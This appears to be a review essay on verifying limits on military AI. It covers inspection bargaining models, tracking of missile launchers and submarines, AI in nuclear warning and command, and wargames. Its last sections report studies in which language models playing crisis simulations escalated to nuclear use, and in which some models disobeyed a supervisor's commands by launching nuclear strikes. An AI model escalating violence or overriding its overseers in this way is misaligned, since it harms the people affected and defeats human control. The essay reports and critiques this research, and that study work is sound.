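WoA is what A would get from a conflict begun while B was open, and VcB is what B gets without a deal, which is 6 here. The 1 at the start is the current period's prize. A will honour the deal only if it gets at least what it could take by exploiting the inspections, and B only if it gets at least what it could have by shutting the inspectors out and starting to arm. Together, these two minimums cannot exceed the total of 20.

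In the example, the condition becomes 7.79 + 0.95WoA ≤ 20, so WoA can be at most about 12.85. Inspections can therefore add up to about 0.85 to A's conflict value of 12 before the deal collapses. Now suppose that each ten-percentage-point increase in the chance of detection above 0.2 also shifts a fixed amount from B to A in a conflict.

| Shift from B to A per ten points of extra detection | Least detection that deters B | Most detection that is safe for B | Is a deal possible? |
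|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.39 | 1 | Yes |
| 0.1 | 0.44 | 1 | Yes |
| 0.2 | 0.53 | 0.63 | Yes, within a narrow range |
| 0.3 | 0.73 | 0.48 | No |

In the last row, inspections good enough to deter B would raise A's conflict value to about 13.6. A would demand at least that much from the deal, which would leave B no more than 6.4. But B could get about 7.15 by expelling the inspectors and arming. So no division of the prize satisfies both states, and no intermediate level of inspection makes one possible.

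This is a formal version of the transparency–security trade-off. The failure can occur even when neither state plans to cheat, because A can't commit itself not to use what its inspectors have seen. A state that turns inspectors away may therefore have nothing forbidden to hide, which is how Coe and Vaynman explain Iraq's obstruction of weapons inspectors before the 2003 war.

The model also extends to two states that can both arm and both inspect. A severe trade-off for either one is then enough to prevent a deal. This matters for rivals with different political systems. An inspector learns little new in a state where a free press reports on the armed forces and civilian firms own the relevant sites. In a state that conceals most of its affairs, the same visit may reveal the condition of other weapons, corruption, or dissent among officers.

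### Telling military uses from civilian ones

The model does not specify which technologies will have a severe trade-off. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) addresses this with two measures.

One factor in whether an arms limit can work is how easily an outsider can distinguish military from civilian uses of a technology. This depends on how different the military and civilian versions look, how separately they are developed, where and how states deploy them, and how quickly a state could convert one into the other. When the uses are hard to distinguish, a monitor needs more access to detect cheating.

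The other measure is integration, meaning how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Cheap technologies with many applications score high. Integration makes inspections more dangerous, because an inspector who examines one application learns about many others.

Vaynman and Volpe applied both measures to 24 weapon technologies. Some of these changed category over time, which produced 29 cases.

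| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | 2 cases, including long-range missiles after 1970. Few obstacles to a limit | 16 cases, including warships. Limits rely on each side's own intelligence or on restricted inspections |
| **Hard to distinguish** | 6 cases, including nuclear material. States may accept intrusive inspections | 5 cases, including drones and cyber weapons. Almost no limits |

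They call the last category a "dead zone". Its one exception, the Biological Weapons Convention, has serious verification problems.

Vaynman and Volpe conclude that attempts to control AI will face "insurmountable challenges", because military AI will look like civilian AI and both will be everywhere. This is an extrapolation, because their data exclude technologies that only improve other weapons, and most military AI is of that kind. They also acknowledge that including such technologies would have made their theory look stronger than it is, because states had little to gain from limiting many of them. "AI" is also a broad category, and the two measures give different results for different uses.

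An undersea tracking network is a mixed case. The position of its cables and buoys gives some clue to its purpose, but a software update can change that purpose. The same sensors can also track surface ships and attack submarines. A limit on where sensors may be placed might need little inspection, although equipment on the seabed is harder to see than a warship. A limit on what the software may detect would require access to the code and to recorded sounds, and that access would show A how to avoid detection.

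Missile-warning software has no close civilian equivalent, and a state uses it in only a few places. These features make it a more promising candidate for a limit, but the important distinction for stability is between software that advises an officer and software that can start a launch without one. Both are military, so a measure that separates military from civilian uses doesn't help to tell them apart. The software is also closely connected to some of a state's most sensitive secrets, and knowledge of how the system works could help an enemy disable it. Vaynman and Volpe explain the acceptance of nuclear inspections partly by the isolation of nuclear plants from the rest of a country's military power. A nuclear command post isn't isolated in this way, so Coe and Vaynman's point that a trade-off is worse where other secrets lie nearby applies better here.

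Decision-support software belongs in the dead zone. Commanders can use the same language models and planning tools as businesses, and one program can both handle supplies and propose targets. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that in such cases states manage behaviour instead of limiting capabilities. But a rival can then respond only after the forbidden behaviour has caused harm.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) accepts that limits on AI in general are unlikely to succeed but makes an exception for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It argues that an effort to build superintelligence would look different from most civilian AI work, and that no economy can depend on a system that doesn't yet exist. The second point is stronger because, as Daley notes, one cluster of chips can serve both civilian and military work. An inspector looking for a superintelligence project on such a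 cluster would see all the work done there.

### Where the model is too simple

Coe and Vaynman assume that monitoring costs nothing, because they consider its cost negligible compared with that of arming or war. They accept that a high enough cost could prevent a deal even with no trade-off. In the example, even a small cost matters. If monitoring cost 0.03 per period, or 3 per cent of the prize, the surplus would fall from 2 to 1.4 and the chance of detection needed for a deal would rise from 0.39 to 0.74. At a cost above about 0.043, even certain detection would not support a deal.

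*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in the most advanced AI. In the model, two countries can cooperate when the monitoring needed to deter a secret advance costs no more than either gains from the agreement. The supply of computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that cheats can reach the frozen frontier sooner, and the other has less time to respond. In Gan's calibration, verified safety research matched by both sides extends cooperation to month 25.5, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8. These months depend on the calibration, but the time to respond would plausibly shrink under any limit on computing power that stays fixed while chips improve.

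The model also excludes false alarms. Coe and Vaynman expect a modest rate of them to make little difference, but an agreement on AI may produce many, because an unusual training run or software change can have an innocent explanation. If each false alarm ended the deal permanently, a 5 per cent chance of one per period would cut the surplus in the example to about 1.03, and even certain detection would not deter B. An agreement on AI would therefore need a way to investigate suspicions before acting on them.

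In the model, arming is a yes-or-no choice, and everyone knows immediately when it succeeds. Coe and Vaynman expect similar results if B could choose how much to arm. The assumption that success becomes public is more questionable. They justify it by arguing that a newly armed state wants to use its strength in bargaining, but a navy that had learned to track submarines would have a strong reason to keep that secret. It could then collect the rewards of the deal while holding a hidden advantage, so its temptation to cheat would be greater than in the model.

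Finally, in the model, each state acts as a single person. Earlier scholars saw domestic politics as the main obstacle to arms control. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic politics is difficult only because the trade-off is usually severe, so each government refuses the access that would satisfy the other's hawks. This reasonably explains hawks who want better proof, but not people who oppose the limit itself. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, begin from AI's potential to amplify a state's power. Better inspections will not persuade someone who rejects restraint for that reason.

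Domestic politics also affects the numbers that the model takes as given. Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, in which technical evidence narrows the range of reasonable standards, but politicians decide how much risk is acceptable within that range. Opponents of a limit can raise the required level of detection by presenting every imaginable evasion as fatal. Ministries and companies in the inspected state can lower the level of access that counts as safe, and may do so for reasons of their own. In Coe and Vaynman's account, Soviet leaders in the 1980s decided that their military was resisting inspections more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect Soviet power.

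Daley argues that these pressures reinforce each other. Fear of spying leads a state to restrict access, the restrictions leave more doubt about compliance, and opponents use the doubt to demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. If he is right, negotiating raises the minimum level of detection needed to deter B and lowers the maximum that is safe for B. A deal with a narrow workable range, such as 0.53 to 0.63 in the example, would be unlikely to survive.

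### Five requirements for an agreement

The model and its weaknesses suggest five requirements: a definable limit, a gain for each side, a high enough chance of detection, limited exposure, and a usable response to cheating.

The parties must be able to state what is forbidden in terms that both would apply the same way. In the model, B either invests or does not, but "destabilising AI" is not an act that anyone could observe. A rule about where sensors are placed, or who can authorise a launch, comes much closer to naming such an act. A measurable substitute, such as the amount of computation in a training run, may also work for a time. Daley calls this a warning indicator, not a measure of capability, and it would need regular revision as algorithms improve.

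Each side must also do better with the agreement than without it, and an equal split may not achieve this. In the example with no trade-off, if A's detection chance is 0.5, B will comply only if the deal is worth at least 7.77 to it. That leaves A with at most 12.23, so nearly all of the surplus goes to the state that could have armed. Even if detection were certain, B would still need 7.15, so better monitoring only slightly reduces what B must get in order to comply. If B expects arming to bring a lasting and decisive lead, A may have nothing large enough to offer.

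The chance of detection has to be high enough that cheating isn't worth the risk, but it may still be far from certain. The chance needed depends on how quickly the forbidden capability would bring an advantage and how large that advantage would be, so one standard can't suit every use of AI. AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University, finds that arms control agreements only sometimes apply stricter verification to more dangerous weapons. It considers less intrusive mechanisms the most feasible for AI. By Coe and Vaynman's reasoning, such light monitoring suits cases where cheating would bring a small or slow advantage, but it would do little to deter a state that could gain a decisive one before the next report was due.

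The inspected state must be able to check for itself that its exposure is limited. Vaynman calls this demonstrable control. The state needs to know what the monitor's equipment can collect and what it has collected, which is difficult if the monitor would have to reveal secrets about its own sensors to prove this. Coe and Vaynman suggest a third party that reports only whether the state is complying, but the state must trust that body to be impartial and to keep the rival's spies out. AI makes the limit harder to set because a government has to consider what future software might infer from records that an inspector takes away today. Technical methods that let an inspector verify compliance without seeing the underlying data could help, as could rules on how long anyone may keep the records.

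The last requirement is that a government would be willing to respond to a violation, and would do so in time. Coe and Vaynman count only punishments that A would prefer to carry out after a violation, since B would ignore any other threat. A threat of war over one undeclared training run would probably fail that test. Daley proposes smaller steps, such as tougher inspections or the suspension of access to each other's markets, and a rapid procedure for challenging suspicious activity. These have to begin while the forbidden work is still under way, because closing the data centre does not remove the capability once a state has trained a model and copied it.

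## Technical assessments of which AI uses threaten stability

How reliable verification must be depends on how much the forbidden capability would help a state that cheated. Governments keep most of that information secret, so outside analysts have to estimate it from physics and open data. Physics sets limits that no software can remove, such as how far sound carries in seawater. Open data, such as satellite orbits and parade photographs of missile launchers, provide sizes, speeds and numbers that analysts can use to calculate how many satellites a task would need and what they would cost.

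Li (2007), working at Tsinghua University in Beijing, used this method in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*. He questioned whether a proposed American space radar could persistently track China's DF-31 mobile missiles, but also concluded that the missiles were not certain to survive a nuclear attack, given the size of the American arsenal. American scholars could check his reasoning without access to either country's secrets. Estimates like his are better at showing that a capability would be very difficult to achieve than at showing that a state has achieved it.

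### Finding mobile missiles

Russia and China carry some of their nuclear missiles on large trucks. The trucks are easy to destroy, so their safety depends on an attacker not knowing where they are. Suppose a launcher moves at 60 km/h. After an hour unseen, it may be anywhere within 60 km of its last known position, an area of about 11,300 km². After ten minutes, it may be anywhere within 10 km, an area of about 314 km², or one thirty-sixth as large.

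The relevant delay is the time between the last sighting of a launcher and a weapon's arrival. On the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, say most unclassified studies assume the attacker would use nuclear warheads to bombard the whole area where the launcher could be. The table assumes, for illustration, that one warhead disables every launcher within 5 km. It ignores the overlap between blasts, so the true number of warheads needed would be higher.

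| Time from last sighting to impact | Area the launcher may be in | Warheads needed for one launcher |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 314 km² | 4 |
| 20 minutes | 1,257 km² | 16 |
| 40 minutes | 5,027 km² | 64 |
| 60 minutes | 11,310 km² | 144 |
| 90 minutes | 25,447 km² | 324 |

If analysts need an hour to find a launcher in satellite images and AI needs ten minutes, AI saves 50 minutes. A land-based missile then takes roughly 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China, so the total delay falls from 90 minutes to 40. That is a large gain, but the attacker would still need 64 warheads for one launcher truck. Faster weapons would help as much as faster analysis. The Foundation for American Innovation article, by research fellow Govind Pimpale, describes submarine-launched missiles that could cover 2,000 km in ten minutes, which would cut the total delay to 20 minutes.

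These areas are upper limits, because launchers mostly keep to roads and an attacker might receive new sightings while its missiles are in flight. But a launcher can stop under a bridge or in a tunnel, where a satellite cannot see it.

AI's main contribution is sorting images. Winter-Levy thinks the United States probably already collects more data than its analysts can read. Suppose a country has 100 launchers among 100,000 heavy trucks, and software recognises 95 per cent of the launchers but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the trucks. It would flag 95 launchers and 1,000 trucks. If a second sensor of the same accuracy made independent errors, and the attacker kept only the vehicles that both flagged, about 90 launchers and 10 trucks would remain. Combining sensors therefore helps more than modestly improving either one. But about ten launchers would still escape, and decoys that look and move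 like launchers could fool both sensors.

AI can't supply sensors, make satellites pass overhead more often or put weapons within range. *Hide and Seek*, a thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), estimates that tracking launchers by radar would take at least 50 satellites and cost a few hundred billion dollars, while the defender could use cheap countermeasures, some of which it already has. MacDonald (2023), in *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, argues that scholars tend to assume a state will operate its launchers badly, and so greatly underestimate how hard the launchers are to track. Lalwani's examples of countermeasures include decoys and netting over roads, neither of which requires advanced AI.

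All of this assumes that the launchers have left their bases. Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, points out that in peacetime Russia and China normally keep them in garrison, where their positions are known. A surprise attack would need little tracking on land. Dispersing the launchers at the first sign of trouble would reduce this risk, but a rival might mistake that for preparation for war.

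Recent wars offer some evidence. *Is the Hunt Back On?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, examines Israel's Operation Rising Lion, which significantly reduced Iran's ability to retaliate with ballistic missiles, and Ukraine's attacks on Russian strategic bombers. It concludes that China's nuclear forces are more vulnerable in the near term than one would expect from their numbers. The operations show that intelligence and conventional weapons can do great damage to forces that were supposed to survive. But Israel needed only to weaken Iran's retaliation, whereas an attacker facing nuclear missiles would have to prevent nearly all retaliation.

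### Finding submarines

Seawater blocks almost all radar and other electromagnetic signals, so navies mainly listen for submarines. Low-frequency sound travels furthest, but it bends and scatters, and modern submarines are often quieter than the sea around them. Passive sonar, which listens without emitting sound, must be large to detect faint low frequencies. The Naval Submarine League, an American association, concludes that better passive sonar will help large seabed and towed arrays more than small underwater drones.

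AI can help to separate a submarine's faint sound from the background, but only if that sound reaches the microphone. Sanchez compared AI with quantum sensors, satellites and advanced acoustics, and found that only AI-enhanced processing of passive sonar offered a real, though incremental, improvement in detection.

Pursuers must also keep track of a submarine after detecting it. If they lose a submarine moving at 10 km/h for a day, it may be anywhere within 240 km of its last known position, an area of about 181,000 km². They must then sift through many false contacts and place a weapon precisely.

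Pimpale proposes to find submarines from space. Radar satellites can sometimes detect the wake a moving submarine leaves on the surface. He says lidar, which measures distance with pulses of light, could detect even a stationary submarine within 200 metres of the surface, though only in clear weather. He accepts that both methods would reveal positions only temporarily, and that underwater drones would then have to follow the submarines. The drones are the weakest part of his plan, because most have low endurance and can communicate covertly only over short distances. Horowitz adds that watching even British and Chinese submarines, which must pass through known narrow waters, would take so many sensors that batteries and miniature electronics would have to improve as well as AI.

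The submarines' owners will also respond. They can jam sensors or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. In a study for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, Clark and Walton advise the American submarine force to learn to use noise instead of avoiding it, and propose methods it could field within five years.

Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, explains that a state can use the same sensor technologies to threaten an opponent's missile submarines or to protect its own from forces hunting them. Russian and Chinese submarines generally stay closer to home, where their navies can protect them more easily. A ban on undersea sensor networks could therefore make some submarines less safe. Limiting where states may place sensors would avoid much of this problem.

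History gives reason not to be too confident that submarines can stay hidden. For parts of the Cold War, the American navy trailed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol, according to the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a summary of work by the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press. Soviet submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters, and Moscow was slow to adapt. Winter-Levy replies that the American advantage was never enough for a disarming strike, because the Soviet Union had other nuclear forces.

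Pruet and colleagues describe a scenario in which AI makes undersea sensing progress ten times faster by 2030, so that by 2040 navies would have seen a century of progress in a decade. Before the last of twelve planned American Columbia-class submarines first deployed, the science would be fifty years ahead of what planners expected at the end of that vessel's life. Pruet and colleagues decline to predict timelines. They point to long-standing work on using AI to detect the magnetic disturbance made by a steel hull. They also mention a search for superconductors that work at higher temperatures, which could make magnetic sensors more practical, though nobody has confirmed a breakthrough.

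The tenfold rate is an assumption, so the scenario can't show that AI will expose submarines, but it does show why a navy might worry about a vessel that takes decades to replace. An adversary would still have to turn a discovery into thousands of working sensors, and the submarine's owner could use AI to speed up its own research.

### Will retaliation survive?

Lieber and Press argue that technology is eroding the protection that nuclear forces get from hardened silos and from hiding. They estimate that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and has about a 90 per cent chance now. At the current rate, firing one warhead at each of 200 silos would leave about 20 intact, and firing two at each would leave about two if the misses were independent. Most of this change comes from greater accuracy, but AI and better sensors further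 erode protection by threatening mobile forces.

They conclude that further cuts in nuclear weapons could be dangerous, because cuts leave fewer targets while the conventional weapons and sensors that threaten them keep improving. That is a good objection to limiting warheads alone, but not to limiting the sensors. They do not think deterrence is finished, because they expect the strongest states to be able to protect their forces, but they expect weaker states with small arsenals to struggle.

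Pimpale, writing for the Foundation for American Innovation, argues that a disarming strike is physically possible but has been too expensive, because it requires finding the submarines and launchers and intercepting the surviving missiles. He thinks AI-assisted research could cut the cost of military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s. If an interceptor cost $100,000 instead of $10 million and a missile still cost $1 million, defending against missiles would become cheaper than building them.

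The accounts of the two rocket companies Pimpale examines do not fully support a tenfold cut in costs. Research and development takes 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, and administration 21 to 22 per cent. If AI made both free, the remaining costs would still be between about a third and a half of today's total. A tenfold cut therefore also needs large savings in manufacturing and materials. His partial answer is that many components are expensive mainly because of research and testing. A device that measures which way a satellite is facing can cost over $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand. He also assumes that the defender's costs stay the same, but a country that is behind in AI could still use older models to design cheaper decoys.

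Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect states to remain able to retaliate under most conditions. They argue that an attacker would have to find every submarine, launcher and silo at nearly the same moment, and could never rehearse the whole attack. If a state has ten submarines at sea and an attacker has an independent 95 per cent chance of destroying each one, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one survives (1 − 0.95¹⁰), and it may carry as many as 200 warheads. Rodriguez, who interviewed them, says a 95 per cent effective first strike would leave the geopolitical stakes unchanged.

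An attacker might hope to shoot down the warheads that survived its strike. According to Pimpale, the United States has 44 interceptors, each with a 55 per cent chance of success. They would stop about 24 of 200 warheads. His plan calls for roughly 100,000 interceptors in orbit. The defender would have years to notice them and prepare, unless the attacker could disguise them.

The disagreement is therefore largely about speed. Pimpale estimates that a state with a large enough lead in AI would take two to five years to build the systems it needed, and thinks it could outpace its rival's countermeasures. Winter-Levy concedes that very rapid progress in AI might create a dangerous period before others could adapt. The defender's task still seems easier, because an attacker needs all its systems to work together the first time, while a defender needs only a few of its weapons to survive. This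 is less reassuring for a state with few submarines and launchers.

According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020), better tracking of mobile missiles can lead to arms races even if a state could still retaliate, because that state can offset the tracking by building more nuclear weapons.

### AI in warning and command

Nuclear command and control includes much more than the decision to launch. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, the retired general Jack Shanahan lists its functions as managing forces, planning, monitoring the situation, making decisions and directing forces. AI that schedules maintenance is much less dangerous than AI that reports an attack or passes on an order to fire, so "AI in nuclear command" is too broad a category for a useful ban.

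Attacks are so rare that even accurate warning software can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a program checks its sensors every hour, never misses a real attack, and reports a false one once in every 10,000 checks. It would produce about 0.9 false alarms a year. If the true chance of attack in a quiet year were one in 1,000, only about one alarm in 900 would be real. Now suppose leaders put the chance of attack during a tense week at 1 per cent. If they are right, an alarm that week has more than a one-in-three chance of being real. A false alarm is therefore much harder to dismiss in a crisis than in peacetime.

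A second warning system can greatly reduce false alarms. If both systems had to agree and their errors were independent, a false alarm would occur only once in 100 million checks. But two programs trained on the same simulated attacks may make the same mistake. Software can also fail in conditions unlike its training data, and an enemy could feed it false signals or corrupt that data. Adding sensors does not prevent these errors if the same flaw or deception affects them all.

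AI also has benefits. Horowitz notes that software that recognised a launch sooner could give leaders more time to think. That helps only if they use the extra minutes to check the warning instead of acting on it sooner. Wargames and experiments can partly show how people respond to advice from software.

AI could also help an attacker break into an opponent's command networks. Winter-Levy considers this the most plausible way for AI to disrupt nuclear command, but also the hardest to assess. An attacker can't safely test its malware on the real network, because the test might look like the start of a war. Even a successful attack might not prevent retaliation. The American command system has more than 150 components, and British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister with instructions to follow if an attack has destroyed the country.

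The most serious danger would be software that could launch weapons without a human decision. By most accounts, the Soviet Perimeter system, which did not use machine learning, came close to this. If it detected a nuclear attack and could not reach the General Staff, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that transmitted the order. Experts disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. Governments have since pledged to keep humans in control, but the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* notes that they have not agreed on what a "human in the loop" means.

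### Why secure states may automate less

Horowitz (2026) links the appeal of these command systems to how well a state's submarines and launchers would survive an attack. A state that expects to lose its weapons or leaders within minutes has more to gain from a system that reacts at once, even a less reliable one, than a state that trusts its second-strike capability and can wait while officers check a warning. He therefore expects the most vulnerable nuclear states to be the most tempted by automation, and gives North Korea and perhaps Pakistan as examples. Senior American officials, who have more confidence in their forces, have shown little enthusiasm for AI in core nuclear roles.

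Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons, such as the Poseidon torpedo, may not be an example of this pattern. Horowitz attributes it to Russia's conventional inferiority to the United States, which could make Russia rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. He also suggests that autocratic leaders may favour automation because they do not trust their own soldiers to obey. With so few nuclear states, it would be hard to separate these causes. Perimeter also complicates his argument, because the Soviet Union built it despite having a huge arsenal. It fits only if confidence in retaliation includes confidence that the order to retaliate would get through.

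Horowitz's other variable is trust in the technology itself. He expects people to overrate a new system at first, then to trust it too little after accidents or disappointments, and finally to judge it accurately as they gain experience. The danger would be greatest if a state that feared for its weapons adopted AI during the early period of overconfidence. Too little trust could also do harm, because a military might refuse software that could help it recognise a false alarm. He presents this as theory, but it gives rivals a practical reason to study AI's failures together, since that could shorten the period of overconfidence.

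### What secrecy does to the evidence

Because of secrecy, outsiders may exaggerate a threat when they do not know that a programme has failed, or dismiss one when they do not know that it has worked. For example, Winter-Levy cites work by Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green which found that the United States was better at tracking Soviet submarines during the Cold War than people commonly acknowledge. This is a reason for caution about Sanchez's reassuring conclusion, even though his physical arguments are strong. Pimpale admits that his analysis is qualitative partly because much of the information he would need is classified.

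Some of the missing facts would be dangerous to disclose, but rivals could study many related questions without them.

| Use of AI | What outsiders lack | What both sides could study openly |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking launchers | Hiding places, patterns of movement, and how quickly sightings reach commanders | How often software confuses decoys with real vehicles, using civilian trucks |
| Tracking submarines | Each submarine's noise, its patrol routes, and the sensitivity of military sonar | How far different signals travel through the sea, using artificial sound sources |
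| Missile warning | Real false-alarm rates, the settings that trigger an alarm, and weaknesses in the sensors | Whether programs trained on the same simulated attacks make the same errors |
| Command and launch | How orders travel, and what happens if leaders do not respond | How much time different procedures leave for a human decision, using invented systems |

Outsiders can study even nuclear command to some extent. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, summarises an American military instruction on missile warning that covers the chain of command, procedures and measures of effectiveness. Researchers could use such material to build realistic exercises without learning how to disable the real system. But the Federation of American Scientists' *On the Precipice* (2026) finds that the modernisation of American nuclear command and control has received less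 attention from scholars and policymakers than that of missiles, bombers and submarines.

Open research can help an attacker. A better method for telling decoys from launchers would be useful in a disarming strike, and better data on sound in the ocean could improve sonar. Studies of common errors in warning software carry less of this risk.

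## Wargames, simulations and surveys on AI and escalation

Researchers use invented crises to study questions that physics can't answer, such as whether an officer will believe a warning from software, or what a government will infer when its rival automates a weapon. In a wargame, players make decisions for the sides in a conflict and deal with the consequences. In a survey experiment, each participant reads a scenario or does a short task, and the researchers vary some of the details at random.

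The random variation lets researchers identify causes. If half the teams learn that a weapon is accurate, the other half learn that it isn't, and nothing else differs, then any difference in their choices that is too large to be chance must come from that detail. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, distinguish games repeated to draw such inferences from exploratory games about a new problem and from games that train people. None of these shows what a president would do with real missiles in the air, because the players know that nobody will die. Outsiders also can't build a game around classified software they have never seen.

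### Human teams and AI weapons

In 2020 RAND, an American research institute, published *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, which drew on an exploratory wargame with AI and autonomous systems. The machines' speed led to escalation that the players had not intended. Players also changed how much autonomy they gave their systems to signal resolve. RAND concluded that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones, and that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to de-escalate. The game shows that machine speed could widen a conflict by accident, but not how much the speed mattered, because there was no matching game with slower machines.

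In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) ran a wargame in which some conditions varied at random. Its 214 players, who had academic, intelligence, military or government backgrounds, formed 48 teams. Each team advised the American president in a fictional 2026 crisis between an American aircraft carrier group and small vessels of China's maritime militia near the Taiwan Strait. The teams first recommended rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. Their briefings gave the weapon either higher or lower accuracy and a well or poorly trained crew. Whatever the teams recommended, the president used the weapon, which misfired and caused casualties among the militia. The teams then planned a response to China, which wanted to escalate in some versions of the game and to preserve the status quo in others.

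China's posture changed the teams' choices, but the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training had no significant effect. It would be worrying if officials really ignored a weapon's error rate, but the game was too small to establish that. If the teams were split evenly, 24 saw each level of accuracy. If half of one group chose an option, the share in the other group would have to differ by about 28 percentage points to be statistically significant.

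Of the teams that first chose de-escalatory actions, 65 per cent switched to aggressive ones after the misfire. Every team experienced the misfire, so there is no way to tell from the game whether it caused the switch. The sample also leaned towards an American perspective, and China's behaviour was scripted, so the results are little evidence of how Chinese officials would interpret such an accident.

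### Language models as players

Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can play thousands of games at little cost, and armed forces may come to use them as advisers. Lamparth and colleagues gave their game to three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and told each to simulate teams. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the human teams did. The newer models matched the human teams on fewer actions, 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. Adding the president's priorities, which included avoiding escalation, made GPT-3.5 more likely to open fire on the Chinese vessels.

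The models were also poor substitutes for people. Their simulated players rarely disagreed, and describing everyone on a team as a strict pacifist or an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference to the team's choices. Newer models have since replaced all three, and Lamparth and colleagues expected the discussions to become less stilted.

In Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues' *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), models made decisions for countries that could negotiate trade agreements, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), every model in that study showed significant initial escalation. Peaceful actions were more common, but most of the models occasionally chose violent or nuclear ones. The article describes similar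 results from a 2025 study of 12 later models, including Claude 3.5, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3, o1, o3-mini and Qwen2.5. These models also have successors now. In the 2025 study, some models disobeyed a supervisor's commands by launching nuclear strikes, and stronger reasoning did not remove the problem.

Rivera and colleagues used another language model to generate the consequences of each decision. Matlin (2026), in *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, warns that this can introduce escalation into a game. If the model acting as referee describes a blockade as the start of a war, the players are in a war, whatever they intended. Matlin argues that nobody should base policy on games that use language models unless there is an auditable case that they are safe, and that for now the proper use of such games is to stress-test AI systems that might influence decisions.

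### Payne's nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) scored the moves with fixed rules instead of using a model as referee. He ran 21 games, totalling 329 turns, between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models led two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each released newer models since.

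Each turn, a model assessed the situation and its opponent, predicted the opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and an action, which did not have to match. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and both sides moved at the same time. Nuclear-level actions carried a 5 to 15 per cent risk of an accident, which replaced the chosen action with a more extreme one. Only the side that had the accident knew the action was unintended.

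In 95 per cent of the games at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, and in 76 per cent at least one threatened strategic strikes. The table gives the results for each model. Wins exclude games that a model played against itself.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Wins with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
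| Used tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 64% | 79% |
| Threatened strategic strikes | 64% | 36% | 29% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 14% | 7% |

GPT-5.2's behaviour changed the most between games with and without a deadline. It crossed the tactical nuclear threshold 17 per cent of the time without a deadline and in every game with one. Its opponents had often treated its earlier restraint as weakness and predicted that it would continue. Payne can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios they came with, but testing GPT-5.2 only in open-ended crises would have made it look much safer than it proved to be.

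All-out war happened three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning and an expanded nuclear campaign, and accidents turned both into all-out war. A LessWrong post, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, takes its title from these numbers and criticises how the accident rule was designed and interpreted. The criticism is fair, because accidents could only make an action more extreme, and three cases are too few to support any ratio.

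The scoring matters more. After each turn, the side that had chosen the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two choices, and a large enough lead won the game outright. Nuclear combat wore down both sides' forces, but civilian deaths did not count towards victory. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. This is not very surprising in a game that took territory from whichever side escalated less, though Payne finds it puzzling and somewhat alarming.

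### Why the model games disagree

A later experiment in War on the Rocks' *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* produced much less escalation. Two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, had a border dispute. The models playing them set their own agendas and avoided war, and did so again when Red received new tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons were used only when the researchers gave Red the explicit goal of resolving the dispute on its own terms. The researchers suggest that escalation comes from the goals a game sets and not from the models. Panda and Reddie instead blame training text, which they think contains much more about coercion and deterrence than about backing down.

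The War on the Rocks experiment can't settle this because it had only a few runs of each version and differed from Payne's in two ways. Most of its players had no assigned goal, and they could write their own moves, whereas Payne's players had to pick from a menu. Four versions of one game, with or without an assigned goal and with or without a menu, would separate the two effects if the same models played each version many times.

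Payne's own data suggest that escalation depends on the model as well as the goal. In his alliance scenario, GPT-5.2 played 40 turns against itself without either side going beyond nuclear signalling. Under the same rules, a 16-turn game between Claude and Gemini escalated to threats of strategic strikes.

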